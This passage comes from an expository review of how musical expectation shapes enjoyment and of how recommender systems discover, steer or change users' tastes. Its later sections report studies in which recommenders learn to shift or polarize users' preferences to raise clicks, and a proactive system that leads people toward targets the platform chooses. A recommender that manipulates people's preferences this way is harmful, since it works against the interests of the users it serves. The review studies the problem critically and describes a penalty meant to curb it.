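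The scans did little to explain the ratings. Gold and colleagues expected the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, to respond to surprise and uncertainty in combination. The effect was not significant across the area they had chosen in advance, and appeared only in a smaller cluster with a looser threshold. Cheung's team had found that part of this region responded to uncertainty alone. *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* (2019) reports that surprises in three real pieces of music sometimes raised listeners' pleasure and sometimes lowered it, and that the same region responded more strongly to surprise in people who were enjoying the music more.

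A surprising chord can also hold a listener's attention for reasons other than pleasure. Omigie and Ricci asked people how curious they were to hear a melody continue. Surprising notes made them more curious, especially in melodies that had been predictable until then. Such curiosity could keep Ruth listening to a track she doesn't much like past the thirty-second mark.

### Newer results that disagree

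Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, asked two large groups of people which melodies they preferred. Preferences followed the inverted U for predictability, but uncertainty had the opposite effect to the one in the earlier experiments. People preferred small surprises in melodies with low entropy and larger surprises in melodies with high entropy.

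The difference may come from the task, since choosing between melodies is not the same as rating them one at a time. The music's range of uncertainty also matters. The average uncertainty of Gold's melodies in the 2023 experiment ran from 3.97 to 5.36 bits, and that of Cheung's chord progressions from 2.34 to 3.86, so even Cheung's most uncertain progression was less uncertain than any of Gold's melodies. This comparison is rough, because the model predicted chords for Cheung's progressions and the pitch and timing of notes for Gold's melodies. These researchers agree that the best amount of surprise depends on how unsure the listener is, but they don't yet agree on whether that amount rises or falls as uncertainty grows.

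Korkor and colleagues found that liking fell as notes became more surprising, instead of following the curve. They made twenty versions of each of ten short classical-style melodies, varying one note from the most probable pitch to less and less probable ones. The 182 people in the experiment liked the most predictable versions best. These people had heard the original melodies beforehand, so Korkor and colleagues ran a second experiment with 93 people and some unfamiliar melodies, and a third with 105 people and phrases from the jazz saxophonist Charlie Parker. Liking also fell with surprise in both of these.

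This is good evidence against the idea that a little surprise always improves a tune. But changing one note in a melody a few seconds long is different from writing a surprising melody. The instructions may also have made participants less likely to enjoy an unexpected note, since they knew the melodies might contain mistakes and had to say after each one whether they had heard an error.

Their answers about errors did depend on style. In the classical melodies, listeners were more likely than not to hear a note as a mistake once its probability fell to roughly 1 in 380 (about 8.6 bits). In the jazz phrases, the threshold was about 1 in 1,100 (10.1 bits). Listeners accepted less probable notes as correct in jazz, but they did not like them more.

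### How a stable liking for surprise changes what a person likes

How surprising a chord sounds depends on what the listener has learned, and people learn musical patterns quickly. Hansen and Pearce describe an experiment in which infants and adults learned to recognize three-note groups in a continuous stream of tones after 21 minutes, using only how often one tone followed another. So each jazz track Ruth hears may slightly change how surprising she finds the next one.

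Suppose that Ruth likes chords with 2 bits of surprise best. In the first week, she gives the E-flat a probability of 1/16, so it carries 4 bits of surprise, and she finds it jarring. After a month of hearing similar chords, she gives G a probability of 1/2, E-flat 1/4, F 1/8, and A minor and D 1/16 each. The E-flat now carries the 2 bits she likes, and it has become one of her favourite moments in the song. Her uncertainty before the chord is still 1.875 bits. Her expectations have changed, but she still likes the same amount of surprise.

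If Ruth's taste is for moderate surprise, the service served it by bringing her music that came to surprise her the right amount. If her taste is for particular chords and tracks, the service changed it. This argument resembles Stigler and Becker's, with learned expectations in place of skill. It also makes the distinction between discovery and formation harder to apply. In the first week Ruth had no hidden liking for the E-flat to discover, but someone who knew her preferred level of surprise and how fast she learns could have predicted that she would come to like it.

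The same learning can make her like other things less. Probabilities have to add up to one, so if Ruth expects the E-flat more, she must expect something else less. The F used to carry 2 bits of surprise and now carries 3, which is further from the level she likes best. A month of jazz could therefore make a pop song slightly less enjoyable without changing how much surprise she likes. The size of this effect depends on whether she keeps separate expectations for separate styles. The music psychologist David Huron has suggested that listeners do, much as bilingual people do with languages. If so, learning jazz might not change how much she enjoys pop songs.

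Some experimental evidence suggests that people like music more as they learn its patterns. In *What Comes Next?*, an interview by the Association for Psychological Science, Matthew Sachs describes experiments he ran with Psyche Loui and others, using music very unfamiliar to the listeners. The more often people heard it, the better they learned its structure and the more they liked it. Sachs expects liking to fall again if the repetition goes on too long. But repeated exposure has other effects too, so these results don't prove that people liked the music more because it surprised them less.

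Korkor and colleagues tested a similar prediction, which failed. In their jazz experiment, listeners heard some phrases three times in a row. They found the phrases less surprising each time but liked them no more, even though they clearly preferred the less surprising notes across the different versions. Three hearings may be too few, or hearing the same few seconds again may be dull enough to cancel the benefit of lower surprise. Korkor and colleagues also note that people's general knowledge of a style usually overrides their memory of a particular piece. A chord can still sound unexpected in a song that Ruth knows by heart if it is rare in the rest of her listening. Playing her many different jazz tracks would then change her expectations more than playing one track many times.

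### Testing whether the preferred level itself moves

Jazz might also raise the amount of surprise Ruth likes from 2 bits to 3. This would be a deeper change in taste, and it would affect her enjoyment of music the service had never played her.

An experimenter could easily think this had happened when it hadn't. IDyOM estimates surprise from the music it was trained on, and if that is pop, it will keep giving the E-flat 4 bits however much jazz Ruth hears. Her favourite chords would seem to have moved from 2 bits to 4, when by her own expectations they were at 2 all along. Gold and colleagues had trained their model for the scanner experiment on Western folk and classical music, so they asked the volunteers for their five favourite genres and confirmed that nobody had named jazz or atonal music. This made the model more accurate, but it also excluded jazz listeners like the one Ruth is becoming.

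A better test would measure each listener's own expectations before and after a month of jazz. Hansen and Pearce measured expectations by playing people a fragment of melody with different final notes and asking how expected each one sounded. The experimenter would then have listeners rate their enjoyment of pieces they had never heard, and plot the ratings against how surprising each listener found the music. If Ruth's enjoyment still peaked at 2 bits of surprise, only her expectations would have changed. If the peak moved to 3 bits, the level of surprise she prefers would have changed too. A randomly chosen comparison group would need to spend the month with more of their usual music, to show whether the peak moves without jazz.

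The pieces in the two tests should also leave her equally uncertain about what comes next. Learning a style tends to make a listener more confident. Gold's and Cheung's results suggest she would then tolerate larger surprises, while Mas-Herrero's suggest she would want smaller ones. Either way, her peak could shift because her uncertainty had changed, even though the rule relating her pleasure to surprise and uncertainty had not. The surrounding music should match too, because people judge a melody partly by the others they hear with it, according to *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* (2023).

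The test would have to work for one person at a time, and most of the existing curves describe groups. Cheung and colleagues averaged the 39 listeners' ratings of each chord before relating them to surprise. In *Does Amount of Information Support Aesthetic Values?* (2022), Grzywacz and Aleem conclude from a wide review that the amount of information people like varies greatly from person to person. If half of a group liked 1 bit best and half liked 5, averaging their ratings could suggest a preference for 3 bits, even though nobody had that preference.

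The experiments also cover a narrow range of music and listeners. The models learned from Western music, the listeners mostly knew Western music, and Cheung's chords came only from hit songs. Effects can be small even in larger samples. In *Bodily maps of uncertainty and surprise in musical chord progression*, Daikoku, Tanaka and Yamawaki (2024) asked 527 people where in the body they felt various four-chord sequences. A surprising chord after three predictable ones produced more sensation around the heart than other sequences did, but the difference was only 0.09 of a standard deviation.

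Finally, the ratings are for a chord lasting 2.4 seconds or a melody lasting thirty, so they are weak evidence of a person's taste. Ruth could enjoy every unexpected chord in a track and still not want to hear the track again. To show that her taste had changed, the experimenter would have to bring her back weeks after the jazz had stopped and measure her peak again with new music.

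## Recommenders built to set the amount of novelty

An experimenter would need weeks to find out how much surprise Ruth likes. Some recommenders estimate it from her listening history and choose items to match. Others order unfamiliar items to lead people towards something the platform has picked. In published tests, several of these systems have got people, or simulated people, to accept more of their recommendations. But Ruth would accept more jazz under any of the explanations for her month of listening, so the interpretation of these results depends largely on how each test worked.

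### Fitting a Wundt curve to each user

*Modeling Users' Curiosity in Recommender Systems* (Fu and Niu, 2023) adds a second stage to an ordinary recommender. The first stage picks the 100 items it predicts the user will like most. The second reorders them by how much each one is likely to surprise that user.

The system calculates surprise from labels, such as a song's genres or a book's topics. It takes each pair of labels on an item and checks how often they occur together across the whole collection:

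surprise of a pair = −log₂ [p(both) / (p(first) × p(second))]

Suppose one song in ten is labeled "jazz" and one in ten is labeled "country". If the labels were unrelated, one song in a hundred would have both. If only one in 1,600 does, the pair is 16 times rarer than expected by chance, which is 4 bits of surprise. An item with several pairs of labels gets the score of its most surprising pair.

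The system then reduces the score for people already familiar with items that have these labels, multiplying it by e^(−λF). F is the average number of times the person has already chosen items with each of the two labels, and λ sets how fast surprise wears off. If Ruth has played 12 jazz songs and 2 country songs, F is 7. With λ at 0.1 (an invented value), a jazz-country song scores about 2 bits for her instead of 4. In Fu and Niu's data, a book labelled "Uganda" and "Humor" scored 19.0 in general, 17.2 for one reader and 15.6 for another who had read more books like it. These scores measure how rarely two labels appear together, so a jazz-country song could score highly even if Ruth could guess every chord.

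To estimate how much surprise Ruth prefers, the system scores how surprising each of her past choices was when she made it, then fits a smooth curve to the histogram of these scores. The curve usually has one hump. Fu and Niu treat it as her Wundt curve, the inverted U that relates pleasure to stimulation, and take the steepest points on either side of the hump as the limits of her "Comfort Zone". The system keeps only items in the upper half of this zone and ranks those nearest the upper limit first. If Ruth's limits are 1 and 2.6 bits, it keeps songs between 1.8 and 2.6 bits. The jazz-country song qualifies but ranks below a song with 2.5 bits.

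The hump could appear even if readers had no preference for moderate surprise. Fu and Niu report that the surprise scores of all the books in their training data form a bell shape, with most books near the middle, so a reader who picked books at random would also produce a hump. To find out what people prefer, the system would have to compare what they chose with what they could have chosen.

Fu and Niu tested the system on old records of books, restaurants and songs. For each user, they mixed up to ten items the user later rated highly with 100 other candidates, then counted how many of the highly rated items the system ranked in its top ten. For songs, five ordinary recommenders ranked between 8% and 20% of these items in the top ten. Adding the second stage raised this to between 27% and 38%. This is a large gain in prediction, but the users made their choices without the system, so the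 test can't show how they would have responded to its recommendations, let alone whether a month of them would have changed their tastes.

A second measure, meant to capture curiosity, is partly circular. It scores a recommended item higher if the user has often chosen items with the same level of surprise, and the system used the same kind of record to decide which levels to aim for.

Ruth's range could also move once such a system was running. After twenty more jazz songs, the jazz-country song would carry only about 0.7 bits for her and drop below her range. The system would have to offer rarer combinations to stay near her upper limit, and if she played them, her next histogram would stretch further towards high surprise. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2019), Abbas and Niu described an earlier version that aimed for the peak of the curve instead of its upper edge, and they already expected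 the peak to shift as people learned. Fu and Niu plan to use this movement to build sequences that take people from the edge of their range to "as-yet-too-alien" items that the system "might persuade them to appreciate". The system would then be trying to form people's tastes with a curve it had fitted in order to serve them.

### Surprise as a change in the system's estimate

Another approach measures how much an item changes a model of the user. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi called this Bayesian surprise, and *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2023) applies it to books. The system estimates how much a reader likes each of 100 topics and how uncertain each estimate is, and it updates both after every rating. A book's surprise is the distance between the old and new estimates, calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard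 measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose a similar system for music rates everything from −2 to 2 and first estimates Ruth's taste for jazz at 0, with a standard deviation of 1. It assumes each rating is her true taste plus random noise with the same standard deviation. She gives a jazz album 2. The estimate moves to 1, its standard deviation falls to about 0.7, and the surprise is 0.86 bits. If she had given the album 0, as the system predicted, the estimate would have become more certain without moving, and the surprise would have been 0.14 bits.

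Hasan and Bunescu multiply surprise by the rating to get a score for serendipity, so a surprising book scores well only if the reader also liked it. The system can calculate this score only after someone has read the book, so to make a recommendation it looks for other readers whose estimated tastes once resembled the user's. It then picks a book that one of them read next and that scored well for that reader.

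Bayesian surprise measures how much the system's estimate of Ruth's taste changes, which may differ from how surprised she felt. As with an ordinary recommender, the estimate would move by the same amount whether she had always liked jazz or had just come to like it. The standard method assumes that her taste is fixed, so each new rating moves the estimate less than the one before. Hasan and Bunescu also tried a version that never lets the uncertainty fall below a set minimum, so the estimate can follow a changing taste, but an engineer has to decide in advance how much change to allow for.

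Hasan and Bunescu's test was too small to show which version is more realistic. They labelled 449 books read by four Goodreads users, marking 54 as surprising because their topics were new to that reader's history, but did not ask the readers whether they had been surprised. The best method scored 56.5% on a measure that combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of surprising books it found. A simpler method, which compared each book's topics with those of earlier books, scored 42.7%. Allowing for changing tastes made one Bayesian method slightly worse at spotting surprising books and slightly better at recommending them.

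### Tests on live users

Novelty competes with other aims on a working streaming service. In *Algorithmic Balancing of Familiarity, Similarity, & Discovery in Music Recommendations*, Mehrotra (2021) argues that such a service needs to consider familiarity, similarity and discovery explicitly. In the simplest form of balancing, the service scores each song on every aim and adds the weighted scores, so the weight on discovery helps set how much novelty listeners get. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The art and science of recommender systems* reports a similar aim from Spotify's Mounia Lalmas, who wants recommendations to balance wants and needs and to deliver a lifetime of content. Spotify listeners who can request music in words can also ask for more or less novelty.

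Spotify listeners discover music both by searching and through recommendations, and both account for a substantial amount of activity (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020). Because listeners also search for themselves, it is harder to see the effect of changing how much novelty Spotify recommends.

A Chinese video platform came closer to controlling what people saw. Its users could only watch what the recommender offered or refresh the page. They could not search for videos, follow anyone or share anything. Li and Tuzhilin's *When Variety-Seeking Meets Unexpectedness* describes an experiment there in September 2020 with 444,765 users and about 38 million viewing records.

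The platform's existing recommender already gave credit for unexpected videos, meaning videos far from what the user would normally watch. It used the same weight for everyone:

score = relevance + α × unexpectedness

Li and Tuzhilin replaced α with each user's level of variety-seeking. They calculated this from how much each video a user watched differed from the earlier ones, giving recent videos more weight. When the level was negative, unexpectedness lowered a video's score. They had checked the measure against a curiosity questionnaire answered by 2,401 Alibaba shoppers, and the two correlated at 0.62.

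The platform assigned users to the old or new system effectively at random. Users of the new system were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on a recommended video and about 4.6 points more likely to finish it. They also spent 39 seconds longer on each recommended video and were less likely to go a day without watching anything. The gains were largest for people who sought either a lot of variety or very little. They shrank slightly in the second week, then held until the end of the month. The company later gave the new system to all its users.

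This is good evidence that tailoring the amount of novelty increased viewing, since both groups had a recommender that gave weight to unexpectedness. It comes from one unusual platform in 2020, and probably neither that platform nor Spotify still runs the same recommender. More importantly, Li and Tuzhilin measured clicks, completed videos and time spent, which can't show whether the new system served people's tastes or changed them.

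Li and Tuzhilin assume in their design that variety-seeking is a stable trait. In the group that got the new system, average variety-seeking rose from −0.005 to 0.023. The average rose from 0.143 to 0.178 among users who already scored above 0.1, and fell from −0.159 to −0.200 among those below −0.1. Li and Tuzhilin say the trait is still stable, because scores were steady before the change and steady again after it in a statistical test. That result doesn't rule out a difference in scores between the two periods.

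So people who sought variety seem to have grown to want more of it, and people who avoided it to want less. But the system could also have produced this pattern without changing anyone's tastes. It recalculated each user's level every day from what they had watched. A user who scored slightly above zero got more unexpected videos, had little else to watch, and so scored higher the next day. Li and Tuzhilin report the shift only for users of the new system. Comparing them with the other group wouldn't have shown whether their tastes had changed, because the two groups saw different videos. The platform would have had to show both groups the same selection afterwards and compare what they chose.

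### Leading people to a target

Some researchers openly try to change what people like, and call the resulting systems proactive recommenders. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) give the example of a streaming service that has just acquired an exclusive jazz catalogue and needs its listeners to go beyond their habits. People often ignore unfamiliar items that appear in the feed without preparation, so ProRL builds a path of intermediate items towards a target the platform has chosen. To lead a science-fiction fan to comedy, it might recommend *WALL-E*, which is science fiction and animation, then *Zootopia*, which is animation and comedy, and then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. Ruth's service could get from soul to jazz in the same way, through songs that belong to both.

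A path has to meet two criteria. It must be feasible, meaning that the user is likely to accept each item along the way, and it must be effective, meaning that it makes the user more likely to accept the target. Hou and colleagues measure feasibility as the average probability of acceptance along the path. They measure effectiveness partly by how many places the target climbs in the user's predicted ranking, and partly by this difference:

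gain = log P(target, given history and path) − log P(target, given history alone)

The probabilities come from a simulated user, which is a recommender trained on old records. ProRL generates many paths, scores each one by a weighted sum of the three measures, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring paths more likely.

At first, within a few hundred steps of training, the system was producing nearly identical paths of ten items, the maximum, for every user. Each extra item added a little to the score on average, so longer paths tended to score higher. Hou and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average reward per item, so that an extra item helped only if it did better than average. They also judged each choice by comparing the rewards that came after it with those that came after the same point in other paths for the same user. In a test on film records, the paths settled at about three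 or four items.

ProRL beat nine other systems on all of these measures for films, games and books. For films, the simulated user accepted items on the path with a probability of 0.85, and the target climbed 728 places. The gain was 2.85, which makes the target about 17 times as probable if the logarithms are natural. When Hou and colleagues scored the same paths with a different simulated user, the gain was still 2.46 for films but fell from 1.12 to 0.20 for games. Both simulated users had learned from the same kind of records, so real people could differ from either of them by more than the two differed from each other.

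The simulated user also has no taste that could change. It predicts what a person with a given history would accept next. In the old records, someone who watched *Zootopia* may well have already liked comedy, so adding the film to a history raises the predicted interest in other comedies. If a platform steers a science-fiction fan to *Zootopia*, her watching it is weaker evidence that she likes comedy, and it may not make her like comedy. The simulation treats both cases the same way. A high score therefore shows that ProRL can find histories that usually go with an interest in the target, but it doesn't show that ProRL can create that interest.

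In *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier proactive recommender on simulated users whose tastes did change. They considered it unrealistic to obtain users' true inner preferences, so they wrote a rule for how those preferences change. Whenever a simulated user accepts an item, her taste moves a fifth of the way towards it. This is the exposure rule of Curmei and colleagues with γ at 0.2, except that it applies only to accepted items. Simulated users also get bored with too much of one category. Over twenty rounds, their liking for the target rose by 0.26 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while under an ordinary recommender it hardly moved. With guidance, they accepted only 40% of the recommendations instead of 56%. These figures show how well the system exploits the rule, but not whether exposure forms tastes, which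 Bi and colleagues assumed from the start.

Neither team's score measures whether the user benefits from liking the target. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that such systems should serve users' interests, but Ruth's move to jazz would count as a success under ProRL as it stands because the platform had jazz to promote.

### Helping people work out what they want

A shopping assistant can also introduce people to unfamiliar things so that they can decide for themselves. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin point out in *Beyond expert users* (2026) that most AI agents handle a vague request by asking questions, which fails when people don't know enough to answer. Someone buying her first hiking boots can state her budget, but she may need to see several pairs before she knows which style she likes, and she can't have a preference about tread depth until someone explains why it matters.

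Saracay and colleagues built a test called CoShop around this idea, using records of clothes, films and books. Each simulated shopper has a target item, which is the last one that a real person bought or rated highly. The shopper's preferences are the target's features, but at the start the shopper can use only a few of them, about 4 out of 37 for clothes. The agent can make more of them usable by asking, showing examples or explaining, depending on the feature. After at most five turns, the agent searches the catalogue and presents five items. A language model playing the shopper then picks one, using only the preferences that the conversation has brought out. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

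Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time when given a complete list of preferences, but only 28% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. The best conversational result among the five models was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes, and the best for books was 20%. Stronger models have come out since. The tested models asked plenty of questions but did not volunteer explanations of technical features, and their examples often repeated what the shopper already knew. Giving shoppers full descriptions of the examples raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate from 36% to 46%, so part of the problem was how the models presented items.

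Saracay and colleagues describe this as helping people construct their preferences. But in CoShop, every preference exists before the conversation starts, and the agent only makes it available. This is taste discovery, much as Della Lena and colleagues model it. If an agent led a shopper to a different sweater that she came to love, the outcome would count as a failure in CoShop but, if the platform had chosen that sweater, as a success in ProRL.

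The team also asked 25 real people to imagine shopping for a sweater and to state a preference on each of ten features. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing the examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after an explanation. Some may have recognized a preference they already had, and others may have formed a new one. The team counted any preference they wrote down, so the results can't separate the two.

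## Simulations of optimizers and users whose tastes change

Suppose a service earns 6 points each time Ruth plays soul, which she knows well. Her first jazz track earns 3 points, and each one after that earns a point more than the last, up to 9. Seven jazz tracks earn 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 42 points, the same as seven soul tracks. After eight tracks, jazz leads by 51 to 48. So an optimizer that adds up the points from the next eight or more plays will choose jazz, and one that counts only the next six will choose soul.

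Many learning systems count each future play for a little less than the one before, rather than using a fixed cut-off. Soul still wins if each play counts for 80% of the previous one, but jazz wins at 85%.

Jazz earns 42 points whether Ruth always had a taste for it and needed seven tracks to find out, or acquired the taste while listening to them. The objective has no term for the difference, so even an optimizer with perfect information about Ruth's taste would make the same choice.

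In a simulation, researchers write the rule by which tastes change, so they know each user's true taste at every moment. They can see how an optimizer affects that taste, at least for people whose tastes follow the rule.

### Three rules for a changing taste

Curmei and colleagues took three rules from psychology. In all three, a user's rating of an item depends on how well it matches her current taste, plus random noise. The mere exposure rule moves her taste a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever she was shown.

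The second rule comes from operant conditioning, the finding that animals and people repeat what brings a reward. In B. F. Skinner's classic experiment, a rat pressed a button more and more often because it released food. Here the reward is an item that turns out better than usual:

surprise = arctan(rating now − usual rating)

new taste = old taste + γ × |surprise| × (±item − old taste)

The usual rating is an average of past ratings in which recent ones count for more, and the arctangent limits the effect of very large differences. The item takes a plus sign after a pleasant surprise and a minus sign after a disappointment. (The published formula subtracts the ratings in the opposite order, which contradicts the explanation that goes with it.)

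If Ruth's usual rating is 1 and she gives a jazz track 2, the surprise is about 0.79. With γ at 0.1, her taste moves about 8% of the way towards the track. If she had given it 0, her taste would have moved 8% of the way towards the opposite point in the musical space. For a listener who already loves jazz, that point is much further away than the track, so one disappointment can undo several pleasant surprises.

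The third rule, the drift back to a personal baseline, comes from hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's happiness to return to its earlier level after a change:

new taste = old taste + γ × (baseline − old taste)

Curmei and colleagues simulated these rules with several simple recommenders. One always picked the item with the highest predicted rating. Under mere exposure, it repeated a single item until the user's taste matched it. Under operant conditioning, it produced cycles. The user enjoyed an item, so her taste moved towards it and her ratings rose, but so did the rating she was used to. Eventually a slightly worse experience disappointed her and pushed her taste away. The recommender kept offering the same item and kept disappointing her, and she lost interest in everything before the cycle began again with another item.

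Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and suggest that the rule may need changing. Still, the rules make different predictions, which a service could check against its data. Mere exposure predicts fairly steady ratings even as the music changes, while operant conditioning predicts swings. The simulated users can change, but they have nothing to discover about themselves, because they start with a taste for every item, including items they have never encountered, and their ratings reveal it immediately, apart from noise.

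### A recommender with momentum

A common way to add variety is the softmax rule, which gives every item some chance of selection and favours those with higher predicted ratings:

chance of an item ∝ e^(β × predicted rating)

A song with a predicted rating of 3 is about 2.7 times as likely to play as one with a predicted rating of 2 if β is 1, and about 20 times as likely if β is 3. Curmei and colleagues prove that when tastes are fixed, no other rule gives more variety for the same average rating. They measure variety as the entropy of what the user consumed, which is highest when she consumes every item equally often.

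They then built a recommender "with momentum", which compares its last two estimates of the user's taste, excludes every item that doesn't lie in the direction the taste has just moved, and applies the softmax rule to the rest. If Ruth has moved from soul towards jazz, the service stops offering her music that would take her back towards soul. As her taste moves further, the service excludes more of what lies behind it, and over time her taste circles around the whole musical space.

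With fixed tastes, this recommender did worse than softmax, as the proof implies. When tastes followed the mere exposure rule, it beat softmax on both average rating and variety. A platform that judged its recommender only by those two measures would adopt it without learning that the improvement came from changing people's tastes. Curmei and colleagues call this arguably undesirable.

The momentum recommender never plans ahead, unlike the optimizer that chose jazz for its eighth play. So limiting how far ahead a system looks is not enough to stop it from gaining by changing its users. Researchers deliberately designed the momentum recommender's method, though. Other simulations tested whether a system could learn by itself to gain by changing its users.

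### Systems that learned to change their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a simple game. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, whatever it does then. A program trained to maximize only the current round's score should learn to defect, and programs with ordinary training nearly always did.

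Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. A copy that happened to cooperate benefited in the following round, so it scored well and the training duplicated it. No one had designed the programs to value the future, and the reward for each round was unchanged. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, learned to cooperate in three out of five runs even without a population.

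They tried the same training on a toy news recommender that learned to predict which kind of article each user would click. By design, putting an article at the top of the page increased the user's interest in its topic. Users also came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. It caused more drift than ordinary training at the same accuracy, but only once accuracy passed 60%.

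Some of the improvement may have come from losing users. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user was left, which makes prediction easier. A real service could become more accurate in the same way, without anyone discovering or forming a taste.

Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so they showed only that the training method increased it. As a remedy, they moved each copy to a different group of users every round so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

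*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) used Q-learning in a system that did plan ahead. The system recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and earned a point for each click. Each user had a fixed chance of clicking on each source, except that seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

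The system learned a strategy with three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried different sources to identify the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mainly showed a left-wing user right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked. For the rest of the session, it showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists' interests did not respond in this way, and the system mostly gave them what they already liked. It used the same strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in training.

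As in the jazz example, there was a loss early on and a larger gain later, but the gain was still small. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the source that had performed best, did about as well. It would have shown partisan users a few opposing articles by chance, so it may have gained a little from polarization too. Kasirzadeh and Evans worry that the system kept learning to polarize users even though a safer method was nearly as good.

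They also propose a definition that researchers can test in a simulation. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if the same training would have taught it to recommend something different in a simulated world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. However, a preference in this simulation is just a probability of clicking. If a user learned from a few recommendations that she had always enjoyed centrist commentary, her probability of clicking on it would rise too, so the test would count her discovery as tampering.

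### A curator that causes what it measures

Economists have also simulated the opposite problem, in which a service does too little to develop people's tastes. Knight (2026), in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, summarizes a model he published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. The simulated listeners enjoy a style more as it becomes familiar, then less as it becomes stale. A curator, either an algorithm or a person, chooses what they hear in order to maximize engagement.

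One version of the curator uses the correct rule for how tastes develop but plans over too short a period. It behaves like the optimizer that looks six plays ahead and never switches away from soul. Knight argues that real platforms are often in this position, because they usually test changes over weeks or months, while people can take years to appreciate a genre.

The other version treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality. Suppose Ruth would give soul music 8 points after a break from it, but the curator has played it so often that she now gives it 5. She also gives 5 to some bland pop that she will never like much. The curator records both as worth 5 and alternates between them, so Ruth never gets a long enough break from soul for her rating to recover. Its prediction of 5 is right every time. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. The curator could detect its error only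 by resting soul for a while, and accurate predictions don't lead it to do that.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that Knight checked his proofs with 1,000 simulated runs. The mistaken curator eventually stopped trying unfamiliar things. Moderate errors in its predictions made listeners better off in the long run, because they gave overplayed music a rest and gave new music enough plays to become familiar. Larger errors made listeners worse off because the recommendations became nearly random.

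Knight's model shows that accurate predictions don't prove that a service has understood its listeners. The model is weaker evidence about actual services, because Knight did not fit it to listening data. He also suggests that an algorithm in charge of all music discovery in 1978 would have dropped hip-hop after a few poor tests, but that is a thought experiment.

He advises platforms to judge recommendations over longer periods, account for the familiarity that they themselves create, and explore more than seems worthwhile. The first recommendation conflicts with the concern about manipulation. Knight would want Ruth's service to look eight plays ahead, because she ends up enjoying jazz at 9 instead of soul at 6. But looking that far ahead also gives the service a reason to change her tastes. Which matters more depends partly on whether the points measure her pleasure or only her clicks.

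### Predicting the change and penalizing it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding the missing term, a recommender's effect on people's tastes, to its objective. Before launching a recommender, a platform would predict how it would change people's tastes and compare those changes with ones that seem safe. The platform could then train the recommender to avoid causing other changes.

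The prediction comes from a neural network trained on records of what users were offered and what they chose. The network uses each user's history to estimate how likely she is to have each possible taste now. A separate formula uses a taste and a list of options to calculate the chance that she picks each one, and training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made get high probabilities. To test a new recommender, the system draws a taste from the estimate, lets the recommender offer a list, draws a choice from that list, adds it to the history and repeats.

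Carroll and colleagues had to assume a formula for how users choose, because the same clicks could come from many combinations of tastes and ways of choosing. They found that the network still worked fairly well when the formula was somewhat inaccurate. An inaccurate formula also made the network's predictions of choices worse, so a platform might be able to notice the problem.

For the comparison, Carroll and colleagues define two kinds of safe taste. The first is the taste the user started with. The second is the taste she would have developed "naturally", since people's tastes also change for good reasons. Ideally, this would be the taste she would develop if she knew about everything available and had full control over how her tastes changed. No user is in that position, so they substitute the taste she would have after using a recommender that picks at random.

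The new objective scores each chosen item by the user's current taste, her starting taste and the taste she would have after a random feed, then adds the three scores. Suppose Ruth's taste has changed so that jazz now scores 9 by her current taste, 3 by her starting taste and perhaps 4 by the taste she would have after a month of random music, for a total of 16. If soul scores 6 by all three, its total is 18, and the new optimizer will stay with soul however far ahead it plans.

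### What the penalty did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true tastes. Each taste was a direction on a circle, and all users' tastes started near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their tastes toward those regions.

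The simulated users' tastes changed according to an economic theory in which people partly choose what they like. They move towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy, while giving some weight to what they enjoy now. If Ruth's feed holds more jazz every week, a taste for jazz becomes easier to satisfy. A recommender can therefore change such users' tastes by changing what they expect it to offer.

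The network learned from 7,500 records of ten choices each. It predicted tastes nearly as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules. It also predicted how tastes would change under a random feed, which was not among the recommenders it had learned from.

The researchers then trained four recommenders. Two optimized only the next choice, and two used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. One of each kind had the new objective. The table shows the average total engagement per user when the researchers used the true rules throughout.

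| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes after a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

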